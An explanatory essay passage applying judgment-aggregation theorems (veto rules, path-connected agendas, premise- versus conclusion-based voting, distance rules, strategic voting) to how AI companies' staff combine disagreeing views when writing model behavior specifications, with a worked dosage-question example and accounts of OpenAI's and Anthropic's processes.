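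Under a *veto rule*, the group accepts each of *P*, *Q* and *R* only if every member accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. Everyone accepts *R* exactly when everyone accepts both *P* and *Q*, so the group's judgments are always consistent. The rule treats the members alike, settles each proposition separately and respects unanimity. It violates systematicity, because the group accepts *P* only if every member does, but accepts ¬*P* if even one member does.

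For the three dosage reviewers, the veto rule gives ¬*P*, ¬*Q* and ¬*R*. The group refuses to answer, and its reasons are consistent with its refusal. But it also denies that the information is easy to find and that most people have a legitimate reason to ask, although two of the three reviewers accept each claim. In a staff of a thousand, one person who doubted either claim could make the whole group deny it.

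No lower threshold works. Suppose the group accepts *P* when at least *a* of its *n* members accept it, *Q* when at least *b* do, and *R* when at least *c* do. If *a* were larger than *c*, then *c* members could accept all three propositions while everyone else rejected them, and the group would accept *R* but reject *P*. So *a* must be at most *c*.

The group must also never accept *P* and *Q* while rejecting *R*. If *a* members accept *P* and *b* accept *Q*, as few as *a* + *b* − *n* members may accept both, and only they accept *R*. So *a* + *b* − *n* must be at least *c*. Since *a* is at most *c*, this is possible only if *b* = *n*. The same argument with *P* and *Q* swapped shows that *a* = *n*, so *c* = *n* too. Nehring and Puppe's general test for thresholds gives the same answer. Their results also imply that the veto rule is the only monotone and independent rule for this agenda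 that respects unanimity and treats all members alike.

Now suppose that the staff are writing the link themselves, so that it is open to decision too. Call it *L*, for *R* ↔ (*P* ∧ *Q*). Members can combine any judgments on *P*, *Q* and *R*, but those three judgments together settle whether *L* is true. Apart from the trivial pairs, the minimally inconsistent sets are now:

- {*L*, *R*, ¬*P*}
- {*L*, *R*, ¬*Q*}
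- {*L*, *P*, *Q*, ¬*R*}
- {¬*L*, *P*, *Q*, *R*}
- {¬*L*, ¬*P*, ¬*R*}
- {¬*L*, ¬*Q*, ¬*R*}

It is now possible to get from a negation to an unnegated proposition. For example, if *Q* and *R* are both false, then *L* is true, because the model shouldn't answer and one of the conditions for answering fails. The chain below passes through all eight propositions on the agenda and returns to where it started:

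| Conditional entailment | Given | Minimally inconsistent set |
|---|---|---|
| *P* to ¬*Q* | *L*, ¬*R* | {*L*, *P*, *Q*, ¬*R*} |
| ¬*Q* to *L* | ¬*R* | {¬*L*, ¬*Q*, ¬*R*} |
| *L* to ¬*P* | *Q*, ¬*R* | {*L*, *P*, *Q*, ¬*R*} |
| ¬*P* to *R* | ¬*L* | {¬*L*, ¬*P*, ¬*R*} |
| *R* to *Q* | *L* | {*L*, *R*, ¬*Q*} |
| *Q* to ¬*L* | *P*, ¬*R* | {*L*, *P*, *Q*, ¬*R*} |
| ¬*L* to ¬*R* | *P*, *Q* | {¬*L*, *P*, *Q*, *R*} |
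| ¬*R* to *P* | ¬*L* | {¬*L*, ¬*P*, ¬*R*} |

The agenda is therefore path-connected, as Mongin finds for the equivalent agenda in the contract case. It also meets the even-number requirement, because replacing *P* and *Q* in {¬*L*, *P*, *Q*, *R*} with their negations gives a consistent set. On such an agenda, only a dictatorship satisfies independence and respects unanimity.

The veto rule now fails. In the earlier case, Reviewer 1 accepts *P* and *Q* but would leave dosage to pharmacists, and so rejects *R* and *L*. None of the four propositions has unanimous support, so the group accepts ¬*P*, ¬*Q*, ¬*R* and ¬*L*. These judgments are inconsistent, because *L* is true if *P* and *R* are both false.

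This result relies on the logician's sense of "if and only if", in which *L* is true whenever *R* and "both *P* and *Q*" are both true or both false. A reviewer who rejects *Q* and *R* therefore has to accept *L*, even if she thinks the two conditions have nothing to do with whether the model should answer. A real policy is usually meant to hold in other cases too, so someone can reject it without committing herself to anything about this case.

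If *L* is a policy in this stronger sense, the three sets that contain ¬*L* are no longer inconsistent. No chain of entailments leads from ¬*L* to any other proposition, so the agenda is not path-connected. The veto rule works again, provided that accepting *L* also requires every member's agreement. So the staff of an AI company don't need a dictator merely because they write their own policies. But by the same threshold test, a rule that treats all members alike would have to give each of them a veto on every proposition.

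### Why only a dictator is left

List gives a five-step proof of the dictatorship theorem, based on which sets of members can get the group to accept a proposition. A coalition is *winning* for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition when all of the coalition's members and no one else accept it. Independence guarantees that members' judgments on other propositions make no difference to whether a coalition is winning.

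1. *A coalition that wins for one proposition wins for whatever that proposition conditionally entails.* Suppose that *X* conditionally entails *Y*, and that a coalition wins for *X*. Let everyone accept the other propositions needed for the entailment, let the coalition accept *X* and *Y*, and let everyone else reject both. The group accepts the other propositions because they are unanimous, and *X* because the coalition wins for it. It then has to accept *Y*, which only the coalition supports.

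2. *The same coalitions win for every proposition.* On a path-connected agenda, a chain leads from each proposition to every other, so step 1 carries winning coalitions all the way round.

3. *A winning coalition still wins if more members join it.* This follows at once from monotonicity. Without monotonicity, the proof uses the even-number requirement. Take a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates two of its members, *X* and *Y*. Let the original coalition reject only *Y*, the new members reject both *X* and *Y*, and everyone else reject only *X*. The group accepts *X*, since exactly the original coalition does, and it accepts the rest of the set unanimously. It therefore has to accept ¬*Y*, whose supporters are exactly the enlarged coalition.

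4. *The overlap of two winning coalitions also wins.* In the dosage table, Reviewers 1 and 2 accept *P*, Reviewers 1 and 3 accept *Q*, and all three accept the link. If both pairs are winning coalitions, the group accepts *P*, *Q* and the link, so it has to accept *R*. Only Reviewer 1 accepts *R*, so Reviewer 1 wins alone. A similar profile exists for any two winning coalitions and any minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, and every path-connected agenda has such a set.

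5. *One person decides everything.* By repeating step 4, one finds that the members common to all winning coalitions form a winning coalition themselves. There must be at least one such member, or the group would accept propositions that everybody rejects. That member's colleagues can't win without them. Since the group must accept every proposition or its negation, the member wins alone, and by step 3 wins in any company. The group's judgments are always that member's judgments.

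Step 4 rules out majority voting. If any two of the three reviewers could make the group accept a proposition, then Reviewer 1 could do so alone, and so could Reviewer 2. They could then commit the group to both a proposition and its negation.

A dictator in this sense is someone whose judgments would prevail even if everyone else disagreed. The group's judgments may match one person's for years because her colleagues find her persuasive or her views happen to be in the middle, but that doesn't make her a dictator.

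List reports that if the group may leave some questions open, but its judgments must still be consistent and deductively closed, the remaining rules are *oligarchies*. In an oligarchy, the group accepts whatever a fixed set of members all accept and takes no view when they disagree. A dictatorship is the special case in which that set has one member.

Mongin and Dietrich proved a related theorem about voting on reasons. The group must decide its premises one at a time and respect unanimity on every proposition, including the conclusions, but may otherwise decide the remaining propositions however it likes. If the premises are path-connected and meet the even-number requirement, one member dictates the group's judgments on all the premises. Mongin notes that the contract case meets these conditions if the judges vote on the legal rule as one of the premises. If they take the rule for granted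 and vote only on the contract and the breach, the case doesn't meet the conditions, and majority voting on those two issues works.

### How do these theorems compare with Arrow's?

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous impossibility theorem about voting in 1951. It concerns groups that want to rank three or more options. Arrow showed that if a procedure always produces a complete and transitive ranking, it can't satisfy all of these conditions:

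- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It ranks one option above another if everyone does.
- It ranks any two options by looking only at how members rank those two.
- It has no dictator.

In a second paper, published in 2004, List and Pettit describe Arrow's theorem and their own as results about two ways of extending the simple case where majority voting works best. In that case, a group faces a single choice between two alternatives, and Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure that meets a short list of attractive conditions. Adding a third alternative leads to Condorcet's cycles and Arrow's theorem, while adding connected propositions leads to the discursive dilemma and List and Pettit's theorem about judgments.

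They also show that neither theorem is a simple corollary of the other. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem assumes anonymity, which is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, and systematicity, which is stronger than his requirement that the group rank each pair separately. But Arrow also requires the procedure to respect unanimity, and List and Pettit do not.

The later theorems about judgments match Arrow's more closely. Dietrich and List treat a ranking as a set of judgments, as Condorcet did, and show that Arrow's conditions then become universal domain, respect for unanimity, independence and the absence of a dictator. The remaining step is to check that the agenda meets the judgment theorem's requirements.

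With three options, "*x* is better than *y*", "*y* is better than *z*" and "*z* is better than *x*" form a minimally inconsistent set. Reversing the first two judgments gives the consistent ranking *z*, *y*, *x*, so the even-number requirement holds. A chain can also lead from a judgment to its opposite:

- "*x* is better than *y*" entails "*x* is better than *z*", given that *y* is better than *z*.
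- "*x* is better than *z*" entails "*y* is better than *z*", given that *y* is better than *x*.
- "*y* is better than *z*" entails "*y* is better than *x*", given that *z* is better than *x*.

Similar chains connect all the other judgments, so the agenda is path-connected and the dictatorship theorem applies. This proves Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties. Arrow allowed ties, and Mongin says that the known ways of deriving Arrow's full theorem from results about judgments are less direct.

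Turning judgments into rankings is much harder. The separate propositions can't serve as the options, because several of them can be true together. Whole judgment sets could, but a reviewer who accepts one judgment set hasn't said how she ranks the others. The company could ask each dosage reviewer to rank all four consistent judgment sets on *P*, *Q* and *R*. That would take more information than their judgments provide, and with four options to rank, the company would face Arrow's theorem instead.

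## What ways out exist, and what does each cost?

A group can escape the impossibility theorems by giving up one of the conditions they assume, and List and Pettit sort the escapes by condition. A group gives up universal domain if it limits the range of views it has to combine, anonymity if it gives some members more say, completeness if it leaves some questions open, and systematicity if it decides some propositions differently from others.

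List and Pettit mention two more options that they think no group would want. A group could accept all its majority views and everything that follows from them. The dosage guidance would then require the model both to answer and not to answer. Or the group could accept the majority views and refuse to draw any conclusions from them. Neither set of judgments could guide anyone's actions.

### Views that line up

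Majority voting fails only for some profiles, so a group whose members never disagree in those patterns can go on using it. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, describes a safe pattern that he calls *unidimensional alignment*. A profile has this pattern if the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Here are five new dosage reviewers, arranged from most cautious to most permissive:

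| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*: easy to find? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Q*: mostly legitimate? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| *R*: should the model answer? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Reviewer C, who stands in the middle, agrees with the majority on every question. The middle person always does when the number of people is odd. The supporters of any proposition stand together at one end of the line, so they include the middle person exactly when they are a majority. The majority's judgments are therefore the same as the middle person's, which are consistent.

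The three original reviewers can't line up, because each is alone on one question, and anyone who is alone on a question has to stand at one of the line's two ends. Reviewer 1 is the only one who accepts *R*, Reviewer 2 the only one who rejects *Q*, and Reviewer 3 the only one who rejects *P*.

If the number of people is even, two of them are in the middle, and the group accepts whatever both accept. Where they disagree, the vote is tied, and the group can stay consistent by always siding with the same one of the two. List also proves that majority voting is the only rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike, leaves no question open except in a tie, and gives consistent, deductively closed results for every profile that lines up.

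The condition is stricter than it needs to be. If three people share Reviewer 1's views, one shares Reviewer 2's and one shares Reviewer 3's, they can't be lined up, but majorities still accept *P*, *Q* and *R* without contradiction. List also allows a separate line for each set of propositions that shares no basic claims with the others, so a reviewer could be among the most cautious on medicine and among the most permissive on politics.

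People may line up on a single scale because they agree on what the disagreement is about. List imagines a group whose members each have a place on a scale from liberal to conservative, and each proposition has a threshold on that scale at which people begin to accept it. A staff might have a similar scale of caution. The dosage reviewers don't fit on such a scale, because Reviewer 2 worries about misuse and Reviewer 3 about unreliable figures, and someone can easily have one worry without the other.

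### Does discussion help?

There is some evidence that discussion can bring people closer to a shared line. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) studied nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts and policymakers, before answering the same questions again. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, such as Texas energy policy and whether Australia should become a republic.

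The study measured how nearly the rankings were *single-peaked*, the equivalent of alignment for rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if one can put the options in a line so that everyone likes options less the further they are from their favorite in either direction. This rules out Condorcet's cycles. The measure was the largest share of participants whose rankings all fitted one line.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in the share |
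|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14 points |
| Moderate | 3 | +12 points |
| High | 3 | −1 point |
| All | 13 | +10 points |

The biggest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on how towns around New Haven should share property tax revenue. On Australia's head of state, the share fell from 83% to 78%. On the issues with a test of factual knowledge, the share rose by an average of 15 points among the participants who knew the most by the end and 5 points among the rest. Agreement on the favorite increased on only four of the thirteen issues, so people weren't simply converging on the same favorite.

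An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussion itself caused the rise. Half the participants discussed the airport before taxes, and the other half did the reverse. In each half, most or all of the rise on taxes came around the time they discussed taxes.

A company should be careful about drawing encouragement from this. The polls measured rankings, and yes-or-no judgments could behave differently. Staff who write rules for a model have presumably argued about them for months, so their questions are more like the high-attention issues, where discussion had no effect on average. But that average combines a rise of 8 points among the best-informed participants with a fall of 11 among the others, and these staff are probably well informed.

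The usual explanation of how discussion leads people to disagree along one line is *meta-agreement*, which means they agree on how to think about a choice while still disagreeing about what to choose. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that this takes far more agreement than it seems to. If everyone cared about a single value and agreed on the facts, they would all rank the options identically. To disagree along one line, they need to see the choice as a trade-off between the same two values, mean the same things by them, and agree on how much of each value every option offers.

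Two of a developer's staff might agree that the choice is between helpfulness and safety. But one might think it safer to refuse a question about dosage, while the other thinks it safer to answer because the patient may otherwise guess. They would put the same options in different places on a line from helpfulness to safety.

Ottonelli and Porello also think meta-agreement is bad for pluralism. People with different political outlooks often mean different things by a word like "equality", and someone who won't accept the shared meaning can look irrational. People can also agree on a policy for different reasons without sharing a way of thinking about it.

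This criticism doesn't undermine the poll results, since rankings could come to fit a line without meta-agreement. List and colleagues point out that participants might copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, though they doubt this is the whole story. The criticism matters more to a company that tries to make its staff's views line up. The easiest way would be to hire people who already think alike, but the company would then lose some of the disagreement that made its staff worth consulting. For example, it might never hire someone like Reviewer 3, who noticed that a safe dose depends on the patient.

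### One person decides

A dictatorship also avoids contradictions, but it ignores what everyone else thinks. If Reviewer 1 were the dictator, the model would answer even though the other two reviewers think it shouldn't.

In a milder version that List and Pettit suggest, one person steps in only when the majority views conflict, and the other members can appeal. They compare this to a corporation, where directors are supposed to keep the company's positions coherent and shareholders can revolt. For the dosage reviewers, this person would have to overrule the majority on *P*, *Q* or *R*, or reject the rule that connects them. This gives the person a lot of power, because conflicts tend to arise in the hardest cases.

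Giving this power to a small committee doesn't help if the committee votes on each proposition, because three members can disagree in the same pattern as three reviewers.

A company could also divide the questions among specialists. A pharmacist might decide whether reliable dosage figures are easy to find, and a researcher who studies misuse might decide whether most people have a legitimate reason to ask. The answer would then follow from the rule. This works as long as the specialists' questions are logically independent, but each specialist's judgment settles one question even if everyone else disagrees.

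### Leaving questions open

Under a unanimity rule, a group accepts only what all its members accept. The three dosage reviewers would accept the rule connecting the reasons to the answer but have no collective view on *P*, *Q* or *R*. List and Pettit think most groups working this way would get very little done. A developer has a further problem, because its model has to respond somehow when a user asks about dosage. If the staff leave *R* open, something other than their collective judgment will determine what the model does.

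A lower threshold can also guarantee consistency. Suppose *n* members vote on *k* propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one. The group will never contradict itself if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. Each accepted judgment then has fewer than *n*/*k* opponents. The group accepts at most *k* judgments, so they have fewer than *n* opponents altogether, and at least one member must agree with all of them. Since that member's judgments are consistent, the group's are too.

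The threshold rises quickly, as these figures for a staff of 30 show:

| Propositions | Support must exceed | Votes needed out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16 |
| 3 | 67% | 21 |
| 4 | 75% | 23 |
| 10 | 90% | 28 |
| 20 | 95% | 29 |
| 30 | 97% | 30 |

Once there are as many propositions as members, the group can accept only what is unanimous.

The formula often sets a higher threshold than a group needs. Any contradiction contains a minimally inconsistent set, so the same argument works if *k* is the size of the largest such set. If the link between reasons and answer is fixed, the largest set on the dosage agenda has three members. A staff could therefore decide twenty unrelated questions of this kind with a threshold of two-thirds. Applying the formula to all sixty propositions would give a threshold above 98%.

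Even so, the group may fail to accept what follows from its own judgments. Suppose four out of ten reviewers accept both *P* and *Q*, three accept only *P* and three accept only *Q*. *P* and *Q* each have seven supporters, which is more than two-thirds. Only six reviewers reject *R*, so the group has no view on whether the model should answer. If it decides to accept whatever follows from its other judgments, it accepts *R* even though six of its ten members reject it. List and Pettit show that adding the consequences in this way never creates a contradiction, but it gives up systematicity, since *R* can be accepted with less support than *P* or *Q* needed.

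### Voting on the reasons or on the answer

A vote on the reasons, like the court's vote on the contract and the breach, is called the *premise-based procedure*. Under this procedure, the model answers even though two of the three dosage reviewers don't want it to, but the company has reasons it can give users and apply to new cases.

The procedure requires the staff to agree on which propositions are the premises. These must be logically independent, because otherwise the votes on them could conflict, but many choices remain. List and Pettit find no independent way to identify a premise, and write that "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". For example, a reviewer may be more certain that the model should refuse than of any claim about who asks or what is on a package leaflet. She might then take the case for refusing as evidence that *P* or *Q* is false.

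In the *conclusion-based procedure*, the reviewers vote only on the answer. This leaves the company with no position on why the model refuses, and little guidance for the next case. If the company later had to decide whether the model should discuss the doses of over-the-counter drugs, it couldn't say whether it had objected to *P* or to *Q* in the earlier case, and the reviewers would have to vote again.

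A group can avoid choosing premises by taking its questions in order and standing by its earlier votes, like the party with the budget. For the three dosage reviewers, too, the result depends on which question comes last:

| Last question | Earlier decisions | What follows | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | accept *P*, accept *Q* | accept *R* | answers |
| *Q* | accept *P*, reject *R* | reject *Q* | refuses |
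| *P* | accept *Q*, reject *R* | reject *P* | refuses |

Each of the three results follows from two of the six possible orders, so whoever schedules the meetings can choose the result. If the reviewers also decide on the rule linking the reasons to the answer, and take it up last, they have to reject it even though every one of them accepts it.

The company could reopen an earlier decision when a conflict appears, but it would then need a way to decide which one to reopen.

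### Choosing the closest consistent position

*Distance-based rules* don't fix an order or a set of premises. The simplest one considers every consistent judgment set and picks the one that disagrees with the members on the fewest points in total. Mongin notes that computer scientists developed rules of this kind independently, for merging the contents of databases. There are four consistent positions on dosage:

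| Position | Disagreements with Reviewer 1 | With Reviewer 2 | With Reviewer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*, *Q*, *R* | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *P*, ¬*Q*, ¬*R* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ¬*P*, *Q*, ¬*R* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| ¬*P*, ¬*Q*, ¬*R* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The rule eliminates only the last position, which is the one the veto rule produced. The reviewers need a tie-breaker to choose among the other three.

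In larger groups, the majorities usually differ in size, so the rule can be more decisive. When majorities accept *P* and *Q* but reject *R*, it overturns the narrowest majority. Suppose three of seven reviewers accept both premises, two accept only *P* and two accept only *Q*. *P* and *Q* each pass by five votes to two, while *R* fails by four to three. The rule overturns the vote on *R*, so the model answers. This seems sensible because it overrides the fewest votes.

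But the rule violates independence. If the two reviewers who accept only *P* rejected it instead, *P* would fail by four votes to three. The majority views would then be consistent, and the model would refuse, even though nobody had changed their mind about *R*. The premise-based procedure would change its answer in the same way. Mongin says every rule that minimizes the total distance to members' judgments violates independence, because such rules treat each person's judgments as a whole.

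This gives some power to whoever writes the agenda. Suppose someone asks the three original reviewers to judge a fourth proposition, that the guidance should include a sample reply stating the dosage limit, and everyone treats it as equivalent to *R*. Disagreements about whether to answer now count twice. The position in favor of answering has six disagreements with the reviewers, while two of the positions in favor of refusing have five. The extra question breaks the tie without giving the company any new information. Independence prevents this trick, but Mongin notes that someone could still influence a result by choosing the language in which the group frames its propositions.

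Distance-based rules can also take a lot of computing. Each additional independent proposition doubles the number of possible positions, so thirty propositions allow more than a billion. Finding the closest consistent position is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on every large agenda. A premise-based vote on *P* and *Q*, by contrast, needs only two counts and one inference.

This may not matter much for a behavior specification. Twenty unrelated dosage questions with four possible positions each have about a trillion combinations, but a company can take the questions one at a time and compare only four positions for each. The difficulty grows when many propositions depend on one another, as broad principles and the cases under them often do.

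### When it pays to misreport one's view

Premise-based voting can tempt people to vote dishonestly. Reviewer 2 accepts *P* and rejects *Q*. If she votes honestly, both premises pass and the model answers, which she opposes. If she pretends to reject *P*, *P* fails two to one and the model refuses. Reviewer 3 can get the same result by pretending to reject *Q*. If both do this, the company will record that the information is hard to find and that most people who ask have no legitimate reason, although a majority privately disagrees with each statement.

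Neither of them would gain from lying in a conclusion-based vote, because each would vote to refuse. The temptation to lie also depends on what people care about. If Reviewer 2 mainly wanted the company to be right about whether dosage limits are easy to find, she would have no reason to misstate her view of *P*.

Dietrich and List proved that a rule that works for every profile prevents this kind of manipulation, whichever propositions people care about, if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. The veto rule for the fixed dosage agenda satisfies both. On a path-connected agenda, the only rule that satisfies both and respects unanimity is a dictatorship. Every way out that gives up independence therefore allows strategic voting in some cases.

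This matters less in practice when colleagues can easily check what someone says. Reviewer 2 would have trouble denying that dosage limits are easy to find if a colleague had a leaflet listing them, but could much more easily misreport a view about whether a reply sounds preachy.

### Which procedure is more often right?

Suppose the dosage questions have correct answers, and three reviewers judge *P* and *Q* independently, each with a 70% chance of being right about either premise. A majority is right about a given premise with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If *P* and *Q* are both true, premise-based voting gives the right answer when the majority is right about both, which has probability 0.784², or about 61%.

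In a conclusion-based vote, each reviewer accepts *R* only if she accepts both premises, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49%. The chance that at least two of the three do so is also about 49%. The same method gives the rest of this table:

| | One reviewer alone | Conclusion-based vote | Premise-based vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 49% | 49% | 61% |
| One true, one false | 79% | 89% | 83% |
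| Both false | 91% | 98% | 95% |
| Average, if *P* and *Q* are each as likely to be true as false | 75% | 81% | 81% |

So neither procedure is better in every case, and here they are about equally good on average. Any majority that accepts *R* also accepts *P* and *Q*, so the model answers under a premise-based vote whenever it would under a conclusion-based vote, and sometimes when it would otherwise refuse. Voting on the premises therefore tends to cause fewer mistaken refusals but more mistaken answers. A company might reasonably prefer to vote on the conclusion where a mistaken answer could badly hurt someone.

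The premise-based procedure has a clearer advantage in larger groups. If each member is right about each premise more than half the time, the procedure becomes almost certain to reach the right conclusion as the group grows. When both premises are true, the conclusion-based procedure does so only if each member is right about each premise more than about 71% of the time. Below that, most members of a very large group will reject *R*, as in List's example of the 60% reviewers.

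The reasons may matter as well as the answer. If only *Q* is false, a company could correctly refuse because it wrongly rejected *P*, and then make a mistake in the next case that depends on *P*. *Democracy and Argument* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004) finds that premise-based voting is clearly better for reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. In the example, the group is right about both premises 61% of the time, whereas a majority of the reviewers are each right about both only 49% of the time. These figures are the same whether the premises are true or false. If only the conclusion matters, the paper finds that premise-based voting usually does better, but not always.

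The calculation treats all the reviewers as equally good at judging both premises. If a pharmacist decided *P* and a misuse researcher decided *Q*, each with a 90% chance of being right, they would get both right 81% of the time. Three moderately good judges can do worse than that, so giving up anonymity can sometimes make a group more accurate.

### Do premises about values have a right answer?

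*P* is mostly a question of fact, but *Q* isn't. A survey might show why people ask about dosage limits, but someone still has to decide which reasons count as legitimate. The rule that a model shouldn't lecture people about lawful plans is a value judgment, and so is the rule that it should answer if *P* and *Q* are true. *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), which also compares the two procedures, explicitly assumes that a true answer exists. Without one, it makes no sense to say that a reviewer is right 70% of the time.

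In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that part of democracy's value is that it applies intelligence to what should be done, though he recognizes that some people doubt whether political questions have correct answers. Someone who agrees with Estlund can apply the accuracy figures to questions of value too, if staff are more likely to be right than wrong about them. Whether they are is hard to check, because no reference document gives the correct answers.

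Even if there are no truths about values, a company may have good reasons to vote premise by premise, such as treating similar requests alike or explaining its rules to users. It can also ask the best-informed people about the facts and let a wider group vote on the values, but then the table above supports only the factual part of the procedure.

### Which procedure do people prefer?

The French psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon has studied how ordinary people resolve the paradox. His paper *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* describes a committee of seven that must decide whether to promote someone to a job that requires a young, trilingual person. Four members think the candidate is young, and four think she is trilingual, but only two think she is both. She gets the job if the committee votes on each requirement separately, but loses five to two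 if it votes directly on whether to promote her.

In two later experiments, Bonnefon had the same participants consider judgments framed positively and negatively. The framing could reverse which procedure they preferred, causing large swings in the collective judgment they endorsed. If a company asked its staff to choose a procedure, their choice might therefore depend on whether it described the dosage question in terms of conditions for answering or grounds for refusing. This is only a guess about a different setting. *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, a survey of the research, found very little data on how laypeople deal with the problem.

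## How do AI developers combine their staff's views in practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of who writes their behavior specifications. Neither account includes a voting rule, so readers can only partly tell which of the theorems' conditions each company gives up.

### OpenAI's open process

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes to it, according to the company's March 2026 post. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and many more, from departments such as engineering, legal and communications, give their views. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" then approves each update.

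OpenAI involves so many people because nobody can keep all the behaviors, the training process and the consequences in their head. This is a good reason to expect extra reviewers to make the company more accurate on questions like whether dosage limits are easy to find. But OpenAI also says that models often face questions with no one morally correct answer that everyone can agree on, and it is less clear what the reviewers would make the company more accurate about in those cases.

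OpenAI doesn't explain what happens when the approvers disagree. Here are some ways they might decide, with the cost of each:

| How the approvers decide | What it costs |
|---|---|
| A majority decides each edit | The text can contradict itself |
| Everyone must accept each edit | Neutrality, because the existing wording needs less support than a change; the text can still contradict itself |
| Everyone must accept the whole update | Neutrality again, and independence, because each passage stands or falls with the rest |
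| A majority chooses between whole drafts | Independence; with three or more drafts, Condorcet's cycle can also appear |
| One person settles whatever the others can't | Anonymity |

Guidance can become inconsistent even when everyone must accept each edit. Suppose that the existing guidance lets the model state dosage limits. It says that the information is easy to find (*P*), that most people who ask have a legitimate reason (*Q*), and that the model should answer if both are true. Reviewers 2 and 3 are now the only approvers. Both want the model to refuse, so they agree to change the answer. Reviewer 3 then proposes to delete *P*, but Reviewer 2 believes *P* and blocks the edit. Reviewer 2 proposes to delete *Q*, and Reviewer 3 blocks that. The guidance now tells the model to refuse, but it still contains *P*, *Q* and the rule that the model should answer if both are true.

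The veto rule for the dosage agenda avoids this because the group starts by denying *P*, *Q* and *R*, and drops a denial only if every member agrees. A company revising a document instead has to start from whatever the document already contains.

An editor could fix a conflict like this only by changing one of the reasons to fit the company's answer, or by changing the answer to fit the reasons. A company that keeps its text consistent in this way gives up independence.

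Some of the combining probably happens before anyone edits the Model Spec. OpenAI says that a lot of the writing is "translation", which means making existing work on behavior, safety and policy simpler and more consistent. If a safety team has settled one question and a product team another, the people writing the Model Spec inherit decisions from two different groups. Unlike two majorities of the same group, which always share a member, majorities of different groups may have no member in common. The two teams could therefore hand over two statements that directly contradict each other, even if every member of both teams is consistent.

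### How much does consensus settle?

OpenAI says its staff can often reach real consensus, which it calls a "pleasant surprise". It doesn't say how often this happens or how many people must agree for it to count as consensus. The staff have to agree on a text, though, and people can accept the same text for different reasons.

Reviewers 2 and 3, for example, would both accept a sentence telling the model not to state dosage limits. If the company later found a reliable way to screen out people likely to misuse a drug, Reviewer 2 would want the model to answer, because misuse was her only worry. Reviewer 3 would still want it to refuse, because he thinks a reliable figure is hard to find. Their agreement on the original sentence therefore gives the company no position on the new case.

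People can also agree on a list of principles without agreeing on what to do when they conflict. Mowshowitz says few people would disagree with the five values in OpenAI's October 2026 revision, but that they are "frequently in conflict". Two employees who both want the model to minimize harm and to be honest may still disagree about whether it should tell a grieving user a painful truth.

OpenAI is aware of this danger. It wants the Model Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and tries to point out where its rules may conflict. In the rule against lying, for instance, it mentions a possible conflict with the rule about being warm, and resolves it by allowing politeness but not white lies. This makes a false consensus less likely, because an employee who approves of white lies can see that the rule forbids them. But it helps only with conflicts that somebody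 has thought of. OpenAI says that one regular reason for updating the Model Spec is that its staff find passages with more than one reasonable interpretation.

Relying on consensus gives up universal domain, because it works only when people's views converge.

### Anthropic's named authors

Anthropic names the people who wrote its specification, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as the lead authors. According to Anthropic's page for the constitution, Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text and revised it several times. Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections, including those on honesty and safety, and was mainly responsible for revising a draft from the fall of 2025. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature. Jared Kaplan helped set the direction, and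 Holden Karnofsky gave feedback and helped coordinate the release.

More than thirty other colleagues gave feedback, as did outside readers, including philosophers, AI researchers and a Catholic bishop. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text for the human authors.

This way of writing relaxes anonymity, because some people's judgments shape the document far more than others'. An advantage is that one main author can compare each passage with the rest as she writes, which a committee voting on one passage at a time can't do. But being the main author doesn't by itself make Askell a dictator in the theorems' sense, because her judgments might not prevail if everyone else disagreed.

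Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. More specific guidelines, on subjects like medical advice or cybersecurity, must be consistent with it, and it takes precedence if they conflict. This rule ranks documents but doesn't determine whose view prevails when staff disagree. In practice it resembles a premise-based procedure, in which the company decides its general principles first and adjusts its views on particular subjects to fit. A team that writes medical guidelines may have to give up a conclusion that all its members support, so Anthropic gives up the independence condition here.

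Anthropic says that its decisions come from its "own official processes for legitimate decision-making". If Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and its users want different things on a safety question, the outcome of those processes prevails. An individual or group inside Anthropic that tries to bypass them has no legitimate authority over Claude. In the passage on these processes, Anthropic doesn't explain who takes part or how they vote.

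Anthropic also gives the final say to the "hypothetical verdicts" of these processes, presumably the decisions they would produce if someone put the question to them. There may be no definite answer to what those decisions would be. If a group takes its questions in turn, as the dosage reviewers could, working out its decision requires knowing the order as well as the members' views.

The constitution deliberately leaves many cases open. Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good values and judgment instead of strict rules, and it sets few absolute prohibitions. This approach gives up some completeness, in the theorems' sense. Staff have fewer propositions to agree on and so fewer chances to contradict one another, but Claude has to use its own judgment in the cases left open.

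Near the end, Anthropic lists several problems it hasn't solved:

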